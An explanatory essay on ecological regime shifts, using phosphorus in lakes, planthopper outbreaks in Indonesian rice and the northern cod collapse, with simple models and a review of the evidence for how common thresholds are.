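Unlike groundwater depletion, phosphorus buildup may never harm the farmer's own crops. Farmers apply phosphorus in fertilizer and manure to raise yields, and what the harvest does not remove mostly stays in the soil. *Phosphorus Legacy* (Sharpley, 2013) describes soils where past applications have left more phosphorus than crops need. A little of it washes into rivers and lakes every year, attached to eroded soil or dissolved in runoff. Mattmiller (1999) reports on a study that found the soil around Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was gaining phosphorus each year and that the lake might take centuries to regain its natural chemical balance.

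Ecologists often describe the lake's side of this with one equation:

dP/dt = L − sP + rP^q/(m^q + P^q)

P is the phosphorus in the water, L is the amount that arrives from the land each year, and s is the rate at which phosphorus flows out or sinks into the mud. The last term is recycling. When algae are abundant, their decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom, and mud without oxygen releases phosphorus it had been holding. Recycling is negligible while P is small, rises steeply around P = m, and levels off at r. The exponent q sets how steep the rise is.

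With r = 1, m = 1, q = 4 and s = 0.6, the water stays fairly clear, with P below 0.57, as L rises slowly from zero to 0.247. At that point recycling exceeds the losses, and P climbs to about 1.98 with no further increase in the input. The lake clears again only if L falls below 0.039, less than a sixth of the input at which it turned murky. If s is 0.5, the input required for recovery is negative, so the lake would stay murky even if no more phosphorus arrived.

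*Comment on "Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management"* (Perrings, 1999) discusses models that combine such a lake with people who decide how much to pollute it. In these models, a policy that leaves people too slow to learn the lake's long-run behavior can change the lake's future.

### How long a lake takes to recover

Farmers cannot simply switch off the input L, because it comes from the soil's accumulated stock of phosphorus. Suppose runoff carries away 0.1 percent of that stock each year, and farmers add only as much phosphorus as their crops remove. The stock then takes 693 years to fall by half. For the example lake to clear, L must fall by a factor of 6.3, which would take about 1,840 years.

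In 2005, the lake ecologist Stephen Carpenter used a model of Lake Mendota to study eutrophication, the over-enrichment of water with nutrients. He concluded that it cannot be reversed without substantial changes in how people manage the soil. *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's summary of the work, lists these changes as less erosion, lower inputs of phosphorus, and new techniques for removing phosphorus from over-enriched soils.

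If farmers cut erosion and runoff by 85 percent, L would fall below 0.039 at once, although the soil would stay rich in phosphorus for even longer. Or they could instead stop fertilizing and let their crops use up the surplus. If the crops removed a further 1 percent of the remaining stock each year, the wait would shrink from 1,840 years to about 170. The forecast of a millennium therefore assumes that farming goes on much as before, and is not a limit set by the lake.

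Lake mud causes a shorter delay. Sondergaard, Jensen and Jeppesen (2001), in *Retention and Internal Loading of Phosphorus in Shallow, Eutrophic Lakes*, found that phosphorus from the sediment can delay recovery for decades after people reduce the input, though the release seems to decline as recovery goes on. The equation keeps r constant, so a lake that it predicts will never recover might still clear once its mud has released enough phosphorus.

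A lake that clears slowly may have only one stable regime and be taking decades to reach it because its mud and the surrounding soil are still releasing phosphorus. UW–Madison Center for Limnology (2024) describes a newer model of Lake Mendota, which Paul Hanson and colleagues built from four decades of data. They simulated large cuts in phosphorus, and Hanson concluded that a lake's resistance to improvement can be a stage of recovery. In such a model, water quality improves quickly at first, as the lake flushes itself, and then much more slowly, as the sediment loses its stored phosphorus. A manager who gave up during the second phase would be mistaking slow recovery for a second stable regime.

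Field evidence is stronger for the persistence of murky water than for the sharp threshold. Carpenter (1998), in *Nonpoint pollution of surface waters with P and N*, states that cutting nutrients can reverse eutrophication, but that recovery is often slow and its speed varies widely between lakes. *TP or Not TP?* reports that 44 percent of European lakes miss their water quality targets, despite concerted efforts to improve them. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* warns against assuming that a lake's response to added nutrients predicts its response to removing them. By contrast, *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* reports that over three to five years, algae in shallow lakes track nutrients linearly, with no sign of two separate regimes.

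### Insecticide in Indonesian rice

The brown planthopper, an insect a few millimeters long, sucks sap from rice stems and in large numbers dries out whole fields. Spiders and other predators, including a small bug that eats its eggs, usually keep it rare. During its campaign to grow all its own rice, Indonesia encouraged farmers to spray insecticide and paid most of the cost. The country became self-sufficient in 1984. In 1985 and 1986, planthoppers broke out across large parts of Java.

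Insecticide can cause such an outbreak because it kills predators as well as pests. Planthoppers lay their eggs inside the plant, where much of the spray does not reach them, and a new generation takes only about a month. The survivors then multiply in a field with few predators. Entomologists who compared sprayed and unsprayed plots in Asia found that the sprayed plots could end up with far more planthoppers.

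In the budworm equation, a modest fall in predation can cause an outbreak. Suppose K = 20α and r = 0.4β/α, so that predators hold the pest at about 0.48α. If spraying removes a quarter of the predators, β falls by a quarter and the low stable density disappears. Once the pest recovers from the spray, it climbs to about 18α, some 37 times its original level. Nobody measured these values in Javanese rice fields, and the predators there may not follow the equation closely. But the example shows how a farmer could spray for several seasons without trouble and then lose the crop after one more increase in spraying.

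In November 1986 the Indonesian president banned 57 insecticide products from use on rice. The government ended its pesticide subsidies by early 1989 and began training farmers to count pests and predators before deciding whether to spray. The average rice yield rose from about 4.0 tonnes per hectare in 1986 to about 4.3 in 1990. A new rice variety that resisted the planthopper spread in the same years, so the increase can't all be attributed to the ban. The increase is still good evidence that high yields had not depended on heavy spraying.

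Of the three cases, this one is the weakest example of a slow variable. Spiders can return to a field within a season if they survive nearby, which is one reason the reversal was so quick. The predators resembled the groundwater in Victoria mainly in that the harvest depended on them and nobody was counting them. The recovery was also easy to undo, and Java had serious outbreaks again around 2010, after many farmers had returned to routine spraying.

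### How far the pattern extends

Salinization and murky lakes are among the possible regime shifts that Line Gordon, Garry Peterson and Elena Bennett reviewed in 2008. They looked for evidence where farming alters the movement of water: in rivers, lakes and coasts; in the soil; and in the atmosphere. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Agricultural modifications of hydrological flows create ecological surprises*, a summary of their paper, highlights the drylands of sub-Saharan Africa, where they saw a risk of two shifts: rapid soil degradation with falling yields, and changes in vegetation that reduce the rainfall it depends on.

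The evidence for these shifts is strongest for lakes, because researchers can experiment on whole lakes and observe them for decades. Salinity has a known physical mechanism and has caused a well-documented crisis, but the estimate of its tree-cover threshold comes from a model. A shift in regional rainfall is the hardest to establish, because researchers can't clear half a region's vegetation and keep the other half as a control, and droughts also have other causes.

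The three researchers also contributed to *Agriculture, water, and ecosystems* (Falkenmark, Finlayson and colleagues, 2007), an international assessment that includes confidence ratings. It lists as "well established" that damage from farming, such as salinization or the loss of animals that eat pests, can reduce food production. Its overview also states that farming has pushed some ecosystems past thresholds, but gives no confidence rating for that claim. It is easier to show that farming can reduce its own food production than to show that it does so suddenly.

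The Aral Sea, which Falkenmark and colleagues use as an example of farming gone too far, shows that a disaster can happen without a threshold of this kind. Irrigation of nearly seven million hectares took water from the rivers that fed the sea. The annual fish catch fell from 44,000 tonnes in the 1950s to zero, with the loss of 60,000 jobs. A lake that receives less water shrinks whether or not any feedback takes over, so most of the damage follows directly from the reduced inflow.

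Many soils also deteriorate gradually. Erosion thins the topsoil by a fraction of a millimeter in an ordinary year, and a crop on slightly thinner soil usually yields slightly less. Soil acidity is an intermediate case because it has a threshold but can be reversed. In the Goulburn-Broken, nitrogen fertilizer slowly acidifies the soil, and Walker and colleagues report that fertility drops sharply below a pH of about 5. They estimate that 750,000 hectares are prone to this. Farmers can raise the pH again by spreading lime, which is costly but does not require rebuilding a forest.

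Altogether, they identify ten slow variables with thresholds in the catchment, including farm debt and public values as well as groundwater and soil. They regard four of the thresholds as known, five as strongly suspected and one as possible. People could reverse the effects of crossing some of these thresholds, while others separate two regimes that maintain themselves. Even crossing the salinity threshold would not end all farming at once, because the ground is uneven and the soils differ, so some fields would fail decades before others. A region can therefore decline gradually even if each field has a sharp threshold.

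The broadest objection is that farming has done well at what it maximizes, which is yield. World cereal yields have roughly tripled since the early 1960s. At Rothamsted in England, researchers have grown wheat on the Broadbalk field almost continuously since 1843, and its well-fertilized plots yield far more now than they did at the start. Fertilizer replaces lost nutrients, lime offsets acidity, new varieties resist new pests, and pumps hold back groundwater. So far, the decline of natural soil fertility has not caused a general collapse.

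When farms can substitute for a slow variable, rising yields are weaker evidence that it is in good condition. In Victoria, output recovered while the water table stayed close to its threshold, and the farms' safety came to depend on electricity, repairs and permission to discharge salt. Whether this is a bad trade depends on how reliable and affordable the substitute is. Lime is a cheap and familiar substitute, but there is no equivalent for a lake, and the people who swim in the lake or drink from it are often not the ones who gained from the fertilizer.

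| | Salinity in the Goulburn-Broken | Phosphorus in lakes | Planthoppers in Indonesian rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people maximized | Farm output from cleared and irrigated land | Crop yields | The rice harvest |
| Slow variable | Depth of the water table | Phosphorus in soil and lake mud | Number of predators, which can recover within a season |
| Threshold | About 80% tree cover; water about 2 m below the surface | Input at which recycling outruns losses; differs between lakes | Predation too weak to keep the pest rare; never measured |
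| Delay | About a century from the tree-cover threshold to the crisis of 1973 | Decades of build-up in the soil | A few seasons of heavy spraying |
| Reversal | Large-scale replanting, or continuous pumping | Decades for lake mud; centuries for soil unless its management changes | Ban in 1986 and an end to subsidies by 1989; yields kept rising |

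## What does the collapse of the northern cod show?

In the farming cases, few people measured the slow variable while it was changing. The northern cod is a harder test because Canadian scientists estimated the size of the stock every year and managers set quotas from those estimates, yet the fishery still collapsed. This happened partly because the estimates relied on how much fish trawlers caught per hour, which can stay high, or even rise, while the fish are disappearing.

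Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, at the cold end of the species' range. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for the Canadian parliament, reports that they yielded about 250,000 tonnes a year for a century before 1950. After that, trawlers could fish the deep water where cod gather to spawn. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Foreign boats took about 690,000 tonnes of that. By 1978 the yearly catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

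### A decade of steady catches

At the start of 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and the fishery soon became mostly Canadian. In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, Baird, Bishop and Murphy describe what followed, writing from inside the government's science branch. The managers wanted to rebuild the spawning stock to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes, and by 1983 they thought they had done so. They then aimed to take about 16 percent of the fishable stock each year. In 1982 a government task force expected the Canadian quota to reach 400,000 tonnes within five years.

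Emery gives these quotas and catches, in thousands of tonnes:

| Year | Quota | Total catch | Inshore part of the catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 | 81 |
| 1982 | 230 | 230 | 113 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 | 98 |
| 1986 | 266 | 251 | 72 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 | 101 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 | 103 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 | 113 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 | 60 |

The total catch stayed between 219,000 and 269,000 tonnes from 1982 to 1990, but the inshore catch was less steady. Inshore boats fish near the coast in summer, mostly with traps, nets and lines that stay in one place, so they depend on the cod coming to them. Their catch fell by more than a third between 1982 and 1986, and inshore fishers began to question the official view of the stock. The drop was an ambiguous warning, because the inshore catch was back at its 1982 level in 1990, two years before the fishery closed.

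In late 1988, the scientists found that their 1987 assessment had overestimated the stock, and they revised the estimate from about 1.5 million tonnes to about 900,000. The 1986 catch of 251,000 tonnes had therefore taken nearly 28 percent of the stock, while managers believed it had taken about 17 percent. Even the intended rate was probably too high. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) puts the sustainable harvest of this unproductive stock at roughly 10 percent.

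Under the managers' own rule, the new estimate allowed a catch of 125,000 tonnes in 1989. The fisheries minister set the quota at 235,000 to limit job losses, hoping this would still keep the stock near its current size. In March 1990, a review panel under Leslie Harris called for an urgent cut. The government accepted the panel's principles but declined to lower that year's quota any further. So the danger was hidden for most of the 1980s but not for the last three years. By then, the quota was hard to cut because the fish supported some 31,000 jobs, and any cut would immediately eliminate some of them.

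In February 1992 the government reduced the quota to 120,000 tonnes, and in July it closed the fishery. Scientists estimated the spawning stock at 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. About 30,000 people in Newfoundland and Labrador, 12 percent of the province's workforce, lost their jobs, according to the oceanographer Frédéric Cyr in *Climate hiccups and fisheries management headaches*. The closure was supposed to last two years but lasted 32, although small inshore fisheries continued in most of them.

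### How the catch rate misled

In the 1980s the assessors estimated the stock from a research survey, in which a government ship trawled at randomly chosen places, and from the commercial catch rate. The survey always implied fewer fish, and the assessors usually settled on a figure halfway between the two because they saw no reason to trust one more than the other. Baird and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the catch rate too much weight.

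The 1986 survey made matters worse by appearing to confirm the optimistic reading of the catch rate. Its result was far higher than those of 1984 and 1985. The water had been unusually cold in those two years, and the survey had also found fewer flatfish, even though few boats were catching them. This suggested that the survey had missed fish in both years, so the assessors accepted the 1986 figure. Later analysis also found the 1984 and 1985 figures too low, but the 1986 figure was much too high.

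A catch rate is hyperstable if it falls more slowly than the stock it is supposed to track. The usual way to write this is

catch rate = a × (density)^b

where a depends on the boats and gear. If b is 1, halving the density of fish halves the catch rate. If b is less than 1, the catch rate falls by less than the density does, which can happen because skippers look for schools of fish instead of trawling at random.

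Suppose b is 0.5. A tenfold fall in density then lowers the catch rate only to 10^(−0.5), or about 32 percent, of its earlier value. An assessor who assumed b = 1 would overestimate the number of fish about threefold. Density has to fall by 75 percent before the catch rate drops by half.

Under this formula, the catch rate can rise as the stock shrinks only if the remaining fish crowd together. Density is the stock divided by the area it occupies, so if the stock halves while its area shrinks to an eighth, density in the remaining area quadruples. With b = 0.5, the catch rate there doubles.

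Something like this happened in the southern part of the cod's range. Rose and colleagues used acoustic surveys, which measure fish from their echoes, and observers' records of 275,488 trawl hauls made between 1981 and 1992. In the early 1990s about 450,000 tonnes of cod appeared in the south, at four times the densities of the 1980s. The fishery and survey indices there all rose while the whole stock was declining. In 1992 about 100,000 tonnes were still in the Bonavista corridor, a migration route across the continental shelf northeast of Newfoundland, and then those fish disappeared too.

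The constant a was changing too. The commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, and Baird and colleagues attribute part of this to a more efficient fleet. If boats become 5 percent more efficient each year, the catch rate rises by 41 percent in seven years even if the number of fish stays the same. Some of the increase did reflect a larger stock, which grew by a factor of about 2.5 between the mid-1970s and 1984. The assessors had seen the index rise as the stock grew, which gave them a reason to trust it.

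The government's survey gives the best picture of what was happening. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, sorted the survey's trawls by how much cod they caught. Between 1981 and 1992, the share with less than 100 kilograms rose gradually from 76 to 97 percent, and the share with 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 percent. But the richest trawls, with more than 500 kilograms, stayed at about 1.5 percent of the total until 1992, when they vanished. A skipper who could find those few rich spots would have had good fishing almost to the end. The survey's average also depended heavily on the richest trawls, which may help explain why it varied so much from year to year.

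### What was changing slowly

The area the cod occupied had been shrinking for decades. The stock once stretched from northern Labrador to the Grand Bank, southeast of Newfoundland. The cod off northern Labrador declined between the late 1950s and the 1970s, and Rose and colleagues found that they had not rebuilt by the end of the century. The cod off southern Labrador declined in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The total national catch in tonnes doesn't reveal this kind of loss as long as boats can make up the difference farther south.

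The stock was also losing its old fish. Cod aged 10 to 20 had once been a significant part of it. In 1990 there were still many fish aged eight or more, but by 1992 few were older than six. Rose and colleagues speculate that young cod learn the migration routes from older ones. The offshore migration stopped in 1993 and had not resumed when they wrote.

Age at maturity changed more gradually. The age at which half the females were mature fell from about six years in the mid-1980s to about five in the mid-1990s, according to *Maturation Trends Suggestive of Rapid Evolution Preceded the Collapse of Northern Cod* (Olsen, Heino and colleagues, 2004). When fishing kills most cod before they are seven or eight, fish that breed early leave more offspring, so the population may evolve toward early breeding. But fish can also mature earlier because they are growing faster. To separate the two explanations,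 Olsen and colleagues used data on 10,778 females to estimate the probability that an immature fish of a given age and length would mature within the year. That probability rose through the 1980s, even though the cod were growing more slowly. The researchers regard this as strong evidence of evolution, but note that cod arriving from neighboring populations could have contributed.

When Olsen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the data available at earlier dates, the trend toward earlier maturation was already clear, at 95 percent confidence, by 1985 in one of the stock's three areas and by 1986 in another, while the catch was still rising. Nobody could have issued the warning then, because the statistical method dates from 2002. The researchers also caution that earlier maturation is a sign of very heavy fishing, not of an imminent collapse.

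Capelin, the small fish that are the cod's main prey, fit the definition of a slow variable least well. They declined sharply off Labrador in 1989, and the whole stock collapsed in 1991. This decline was fast, and cod fishing did not obviously cause it. Capelin resemble a slow variable because their numbers have stayed below their earlier level for 35 years, setting the conditions for cod throughout that time.

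The cod's range and age structure fit the idea of a slow variable better, since fishing shrank the range and removed older fish over decades, and neither change showed in the catch. But even these variables changed quickly at the end, when much of what was left of the range and the older age groups disappeared between 1989 and 1992, too fast for a government used to setting one quota a year to respond.

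### Overfishing or cold water

In 1994, the biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued that fishing had caused the collapse. They thought boats had depleted local groups of cod one after another, from north to south, and that the fish had not moved south themselves. Two years later, Hutchings reviewed the competing explanations and concluded that excessive fishing was the "sole significant cause."

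An alternative explanation was that too few young cod had survived to replace the adults. Baird and colleagues had blamed the recent decline on very small numbers of fish born in 1983 and 1984. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested this explanation on six Canadian cod populations and found no shortage among the fish that should have been spawning when the stocks collapsed. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20 percent. So there seem to have been enough young fish, but something killed them before they could spawn.

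Rose and colleagues agreed that fishing had been unsustainable but thought the environment had contributed substantially. The late 1980s and early 1990s were among the coldest years on record, and they argued that the cod had moved south, toward warmer water and capelin. If so, northern fish should have turned up in the south. Cod make proteins that keep their blood from freezing, and northern fish make more of them. Over 14 winters, Rose's group kept southern-caught cod in tanks of seawater and measured these proteins. In the early 1990s the level rose to that of northern cod. Cod caught in the south also began to have as many vertebrae as northern cod and, like them, to weigh about 25 percent less for their age. None of these findings is conclusive alone, but local depletion doesn't predict any of them.

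The timing also counts against fishing as the only cause. The spawning stock kept falling until 1995, three years after Canada closed the fishery. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the yearly rate of natural mortality (M), which covers deaths from anything other than fishing, rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. The share of fish that survive a year is e^(−M), so natural causes kill about a third of adult cod in a year at a rate of 0.4 and 92 percent at 2.5.

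That estimate is less solid than it looks, because natural deaths aren't observed directly. A stock model estimates them from the fish that disappear without appearing in the catch, so unreported catches can be counted as natural deaths. The Canadian model makes some allowance for underreporting. But more than 50 European trawlers were fishing just outside Canadian waters in the early 1990s, and Rose and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know how much those trawlers caught.

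Stronger evidence for an environmental cause comes from fish that hardly anyone was trying to catch. Cyr and seven co-authors divided 75 years of climate records into warm and cold phases lasting three to 20 years and compared them with the productivity of the region's fish. Memorial University's summary of their work, *Shifting environmental conditions contribute to northern cod collapse and recovery* (2025), reports that several species with no fishery of their own also collapsed in the cold of the early 1990s. Trawlers may have caught some of these fish by accident, but that is unlikely to explain all of the collapses.

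In *Climate hiccups and fisheries management headaches*, Cyr adds that the huge catches of the 1960s followed a long warm period that may have delayed the stock's response to overfishing. The stock partly collapsed during the cold early 1970s, then collapsed again in 1991, the coldest year in the record. If this is right, good conditions hid the damage before each collapse.

The two accounts differ less than the argument between them suggests. Rose and colleagues say that the catastrophic declines would not have happened without the fisheries, and according to the 2026 assessment, fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. Fishing probably used up the stock's ability to withstand a bad period, as Holling argued it had for the Lake Michigan trout, and the cold and the loss of capelin then triggered the collapse, as the lamprey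 had there. It is hard to maintain either that fishing was the sole significant cause or that the cold would have caused the collapse on its own.

### The stock in 2026

Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 and authorized total catches of 21,317 tonnes in the first season and 42,867 in the second. The assessment published in July 2026 puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 423,000 to 696,000. That is 2.3 times the limit below which Canada classifies a stock as critical. The assessment gives a 70 percent probability that the stock is in the "Healthy Zone."

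Both boundaries are percentages of the spawning stock calculated to give the maximum sustainable yield. The limit is 40 percent of that figure, and the Healthy Zone begins at 80 percent. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warns that it has had to revise the figure downward, partly because of changes in the fish, such as their weight. Both boundaries fell with it, so the cod's apparent status has tended to improve from one assessment to the next by more than the growth in biomass justifies.

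The fishery from the worked example shows how this happens. The stock that gives the maximum yield is K/2, so a limit set at 40 percent of that stock is 0.2K. When the habitat deteriorates and K falls from 100 to 80, the limit drops from 20 to 16. A stock that stays at 18 therefore goes from below the limit to above it.

For the real cod, the published ratios imply a limit of about 240,000 tonnes and a Healthy Zone that starts at about 475,000. After 1977, managers set a target of at least 1.2 million. The figures come from different models and are not strictly comparable, but the difference in models is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

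The warning applies more to the reopening than to what has happened since. The spawning stock barely changed between 2016 and 2024, and the stock left the Critical Zone after the department revised its model and its limit. But the spawning stock estimate then rose from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. That is a rise from 1.4 to 2.3 times the same fixed limit, so most of the latest improvement reflects more fish.

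Conflicting data is still a problem. Fishers have returned fewer tags from marked cod than the larger catches should have produced, and the assessors don't know why. They dropped all tagging data since 2020 because it was making their estimates unstable. Keeping it would probably have been the more optimistic choice, since few returned tags would normally mean that boats were taking a small share of a large stock.

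In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes for one season only (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*). Conservation groups objected. In *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026), Oceana Canada accused the department of shifting its benchmarks and overlooking the shortage of older fish. It expected the total catch, including foreign and recreational fishing, to exceed 65,000 tonnes. Oceans North (2026) wanted to hold the total at 42,867 tonnes until the stock had grown for longer, and pointed out that nobody fully monitors the recreational catch.

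In Forward (2026), *In cod we trust*, the fisheries scientist Tyler Eddy defends the quota, saying that boats have been taking about 5 to 7 percent of the stock a year, compared with an international standard of about 20 percent. In the official projections, the scenario closest to the quota, a total catch of 64,301 tonnes, leaves a 44 percent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5 percent chance that it will be back in the Critical Zone. The quota is far more cautious than the policy of the 1980s, but less cautious than it sounds, because cod have become lighter for their age since 2015 and each tonne caught now removes more fish.

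### Hysteresis or a changed sea

Fishing has killed less than 5 percent of adult cod a year since 2004, but the stock is still far smaller than it was in the early 1960s. This could be hysteresis, with some feedback keeping the stock small even though fishing has almost stopped. Or the sea may support fewer cod than it once did, in which case the stock is about as large as current conditions allow.

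Stopping the fishing was not enough for the northern cod to recover. Rose and colleagues cite a model that assumed fish populations grow back at a fixed rate and predicted more than 1.5 million tonnes of northern cod by 1997. The actual figure was closer to a tenth of that. In *Identifying and assessing nonlinear drivers of capelin and Atlantic cod population dynamics*, Steele, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the events of the early 1990s as a regime shift, and note that cod and capelin have mostly remained unproductive since then despite light fishing and a return to average climate.

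Rose and colleagues report that cod spawning in the south from 1991 to 1993 produced almost no surviving young, while a small amount of spawning on the northern shelf in 1994 immediately raised the number of juveniles. This could create a feedback in which the stock needs fish in the north to grow, but fish will not move north until the stock has grown. Such a feedback need not be permanent. Norwegian spring-spawning herring, which overfishing had devastated by the 1970s, resumed their full migration after almost three decades in a much smaller area.

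Other evidence points toward the environment. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, by Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, examined 20 cod stocks and found that spawners could still produce many potential replacements when they were scarce. That counts against the simplest kind of hysteresis, in which scarce fish fail to breed. The 2026 assessment is consistent with this finding, because the number of young northern cod has averaged about 80 percent of its pre-1990 level since 2015. Most of the natural mortality estimated in the assessment since 2010 is linked to the supply of capelin.

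Above all, the old conditions have never returned, and hysteresis can't be tested until they do. Capelin remain below their former numbers. According to Cyr, warm and cold phases have alternated quickly since the late 1990s, and nothing like the long warm spell of the 1950s and 1960s has recurred. When conditions improved after 2020, with warmer water and more capelin, the cod increased quickly even though catches were rising. A stock held down by a strong feedback of its own would have responded more slowly.

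The shortage of capelin, which cod eat, is part of a trap only if cod help to keep capelin scarce. Steele and colleagues conclude that capelin abundance drives cod abundance and not the reverse, which would make the shortage an outside condition. The evidence for this is thin, because their statistical method does not reliably distinguish cause from effect when two populations rise and fall together. It also implied that catching more cod produces more cod, a result they reject as spurious.

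Cod off Newfoundland's south coast, a separate stock that managers call 3Ps, show that a warmer sea is not enough for recovery. Fagan (2026), in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*, reported in November that preliminary data put this stock at some of its lowest levels ever, with no sign of recovery despite a rebuilding plan. Government scientists also found fish that prefer warmer water beginning to spawn there. The same warming might help cod at the cold end of their range and harm them farther south. But the main survey figures were unavailable for 2026, and low numbers alone don't show whether the stock is trapped or its habitat has become too warm.

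The answer affects how far managers should trust the lowered reference points. If the sea now supports fewer cod, a smaller target is realistic, and keeping the old one could close the fishery permanently while managers wait for a recovery that cannot happen. If the cod are stuck in a low regime, managers who adopt the smaller target accept the damage as normal and encourage fishing when waiting would help the stock most. Hysteresis would become the better explanation if capelin eventually returned to their 1980s numbers and the cod still did not recover.

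## How common are real thresholds?

The collapse of the northern cod and the salt damage in southeastern Australia became textbook cases because they were so severe. A fishery that shrinks by 2 percent a year seldom becomes famous. Well-known collapses can therefore show that hidden regime shifts happen, and how, but not how often. To estimate their frequency, researchers have to study many ecosystems without selecting the dramatic ones.

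### Thousands of field studies

In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues searched for thresholds in 4,601 results from field experiments and observations. Each result was the difference in some process, such as plant growth, between a disturbed site and an undisturbed one, such as a fertilized meadow and an unfertilized one. The results formed 36 sets, each covering one kind of pressure, such as warming or fertilizer, at many strengths.

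The researchers ran three tests on each of the 36 sets. In 23, the response changed as the pressure increased. In eight, the spread of responses changed too, as expected if some sites had crossed a threshold and others had not. But only three of those eight fitted a new kind of response above a threshold: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of microbes in fertilized soil. In the last test, the researchers looked for two separate clusters of responses, which should appear if there are two regimes, and found them in none of the 36 sets.

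Hillebrand's group concluded that ecosystems mostly respond gradually, with a lot of variation, and that safe limits probably can't be quantified. Four researchers, three of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, replied in 2021 that the analysis did not invalidate the evidence for thresholds in particular ecosystems. They argued that a study can miss a threshold because of noise, differences between sites, or the wrong timescale.

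The argument about noise is sound, and Hillebrand's own simulations support it. The tests found thresholds in clean artificial data, but the cluster test failed once the researchers added moderate noise. Two equal bell-shaped clusters form two visible peaks only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. A threshold that halved plant growth would therefore leave only one peak if growth already typically varied between sites by more than about 40 percent. The real data varied far more than that, with some responses changing more than fivefold even under the weakest pressures. Finding no clusters in 36 sets of data is therefore weak evidence that thresholds are rare, though it is no evidence that they are common.

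Averaging across sites is a smaller problem. Suppose 100 lakes each turn murky suddenly, at phosphorus levels spread evenly between 50 and 150 units. Their average murkiness rises in a straight line over that range, which hides the sudden changes. But Hillebrand's group also examined the individual responses, which would still form two clusters. In simulations without noise, the tests found thresholds even when the thresholds differed between sites. Averaging therefore hides a threshold mainly when the data are also noisy.

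The objection that the studies were too short matters most for slow variables. The studies rarely lasted longer than tens of generations of the organisms involved, which for algae means weeks or months, while lake mud changes over decades. An experimenter who cleared trees in the Goulburn-Broken catchment and measured the pasture for ten years would have missed the salt. Hillebrand's group answered that there is no strong reason to expect more crossings as time passes, and that thresholds would be untestable if people could always blame their absence on short studies. The first answer is unconvincing where a known process, such as rising groundwater, takes a century. The second is fair, and anyone who raises the objection should be able to name the slow variable and estimate how long it takes to change, so that others can check the claim against long records.

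### Shallow lakes over several years

Such records exist for shallow lakes, which ecologists have long regarded as the best example of two regimes. Across 2,986 summer averages for 902 lakes in Denmark and North America, algae increased in a straight line with nutrients. If two regimes exist, lakes with the same nutrient level should fall into a clear-water group and a murky group. Averaging several years for each lake should make the groups easier to see, because it evens out differences between years.

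No groups appeared. With five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80 percent of the variation in algae. The researchers also simulated lakes with and without two regimes, and the real lakes closely resembled the simulated lakes that did not have two regimes. This is better evidence than a failed search alone, because the simulations showed the researchers what two regimes would have looked like.

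However, only 99 lakes in the study had enough data for a five-year average, and only 27 of those remained when the researchers narrowed the analysis to a middle range of nutrient levels. Their main simulation also made the two regimes very different, with algae increasing three times as steeply in one as in the other, so they might have missed subtler differences.

The study also took the nutrients in the water as given. In the phosphorus equation used earlier for lakes, the two regimes differ in how much phosphorus the water holds for the same input from the land, and the amount of algae could match that phosphorus perfectly in both regimes. The lakes in the study all had an average depth of less than three meters, which excludes lakes like Mendota. The result is strong evidence against the idea that plants and algae create two regimes in shallow lakes, but much weaker evidence against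 the idea that phosphorus recycled from mud can create two regimes.

Experience with fish removal supports the same conclusion. Where nutrients stayed high, lakes cleared by removing fish usually turned murky again within five to ten years. The clear water, once taken as proof of a second regime, was a long but temporary departure from the murky state.

### Sudden changes in fish stocks

Abrupt changes look more common at sea. Vert-pre, Amoroso and colleagues (2013), in *Frequency and intensity of productivity regime shifts in marine fish stocks*, calculated how much 230 stocks produced each year:

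production = next year's biomass − this year's biomass + catch

If a fish stock grows from 100,000 to 105,000 tonnes while boats catch 10,000, it has produced 15,000 tonnes. The researchers then tested which of four explanations best fitted each stock. Production depended on stock size in 18.3 percent of cases. In 38.6 percent it jumped between high and low periods unrelated to stock size, in 30.5 percent both effects were present, and in 12.6 percent it varied at random. So about 69 percent of stocks showed jumps, or 72 percent after correcting for errors in the method.

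That method had no option for a gradual change, and Vert-pre and colleagues acknowledged that some of the shifts might have been gradual. In *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries*, Pélissié, Devictor and colleagues (2026) also allowed for straight and curved trends, and required a second method to agree on the date of any abrupt shift. They found abrupt shifts in 25.7 percent of 315 stocks. Without the second method the figure was 51.4 percent, so the choice of test alone can double the apparent frequency.

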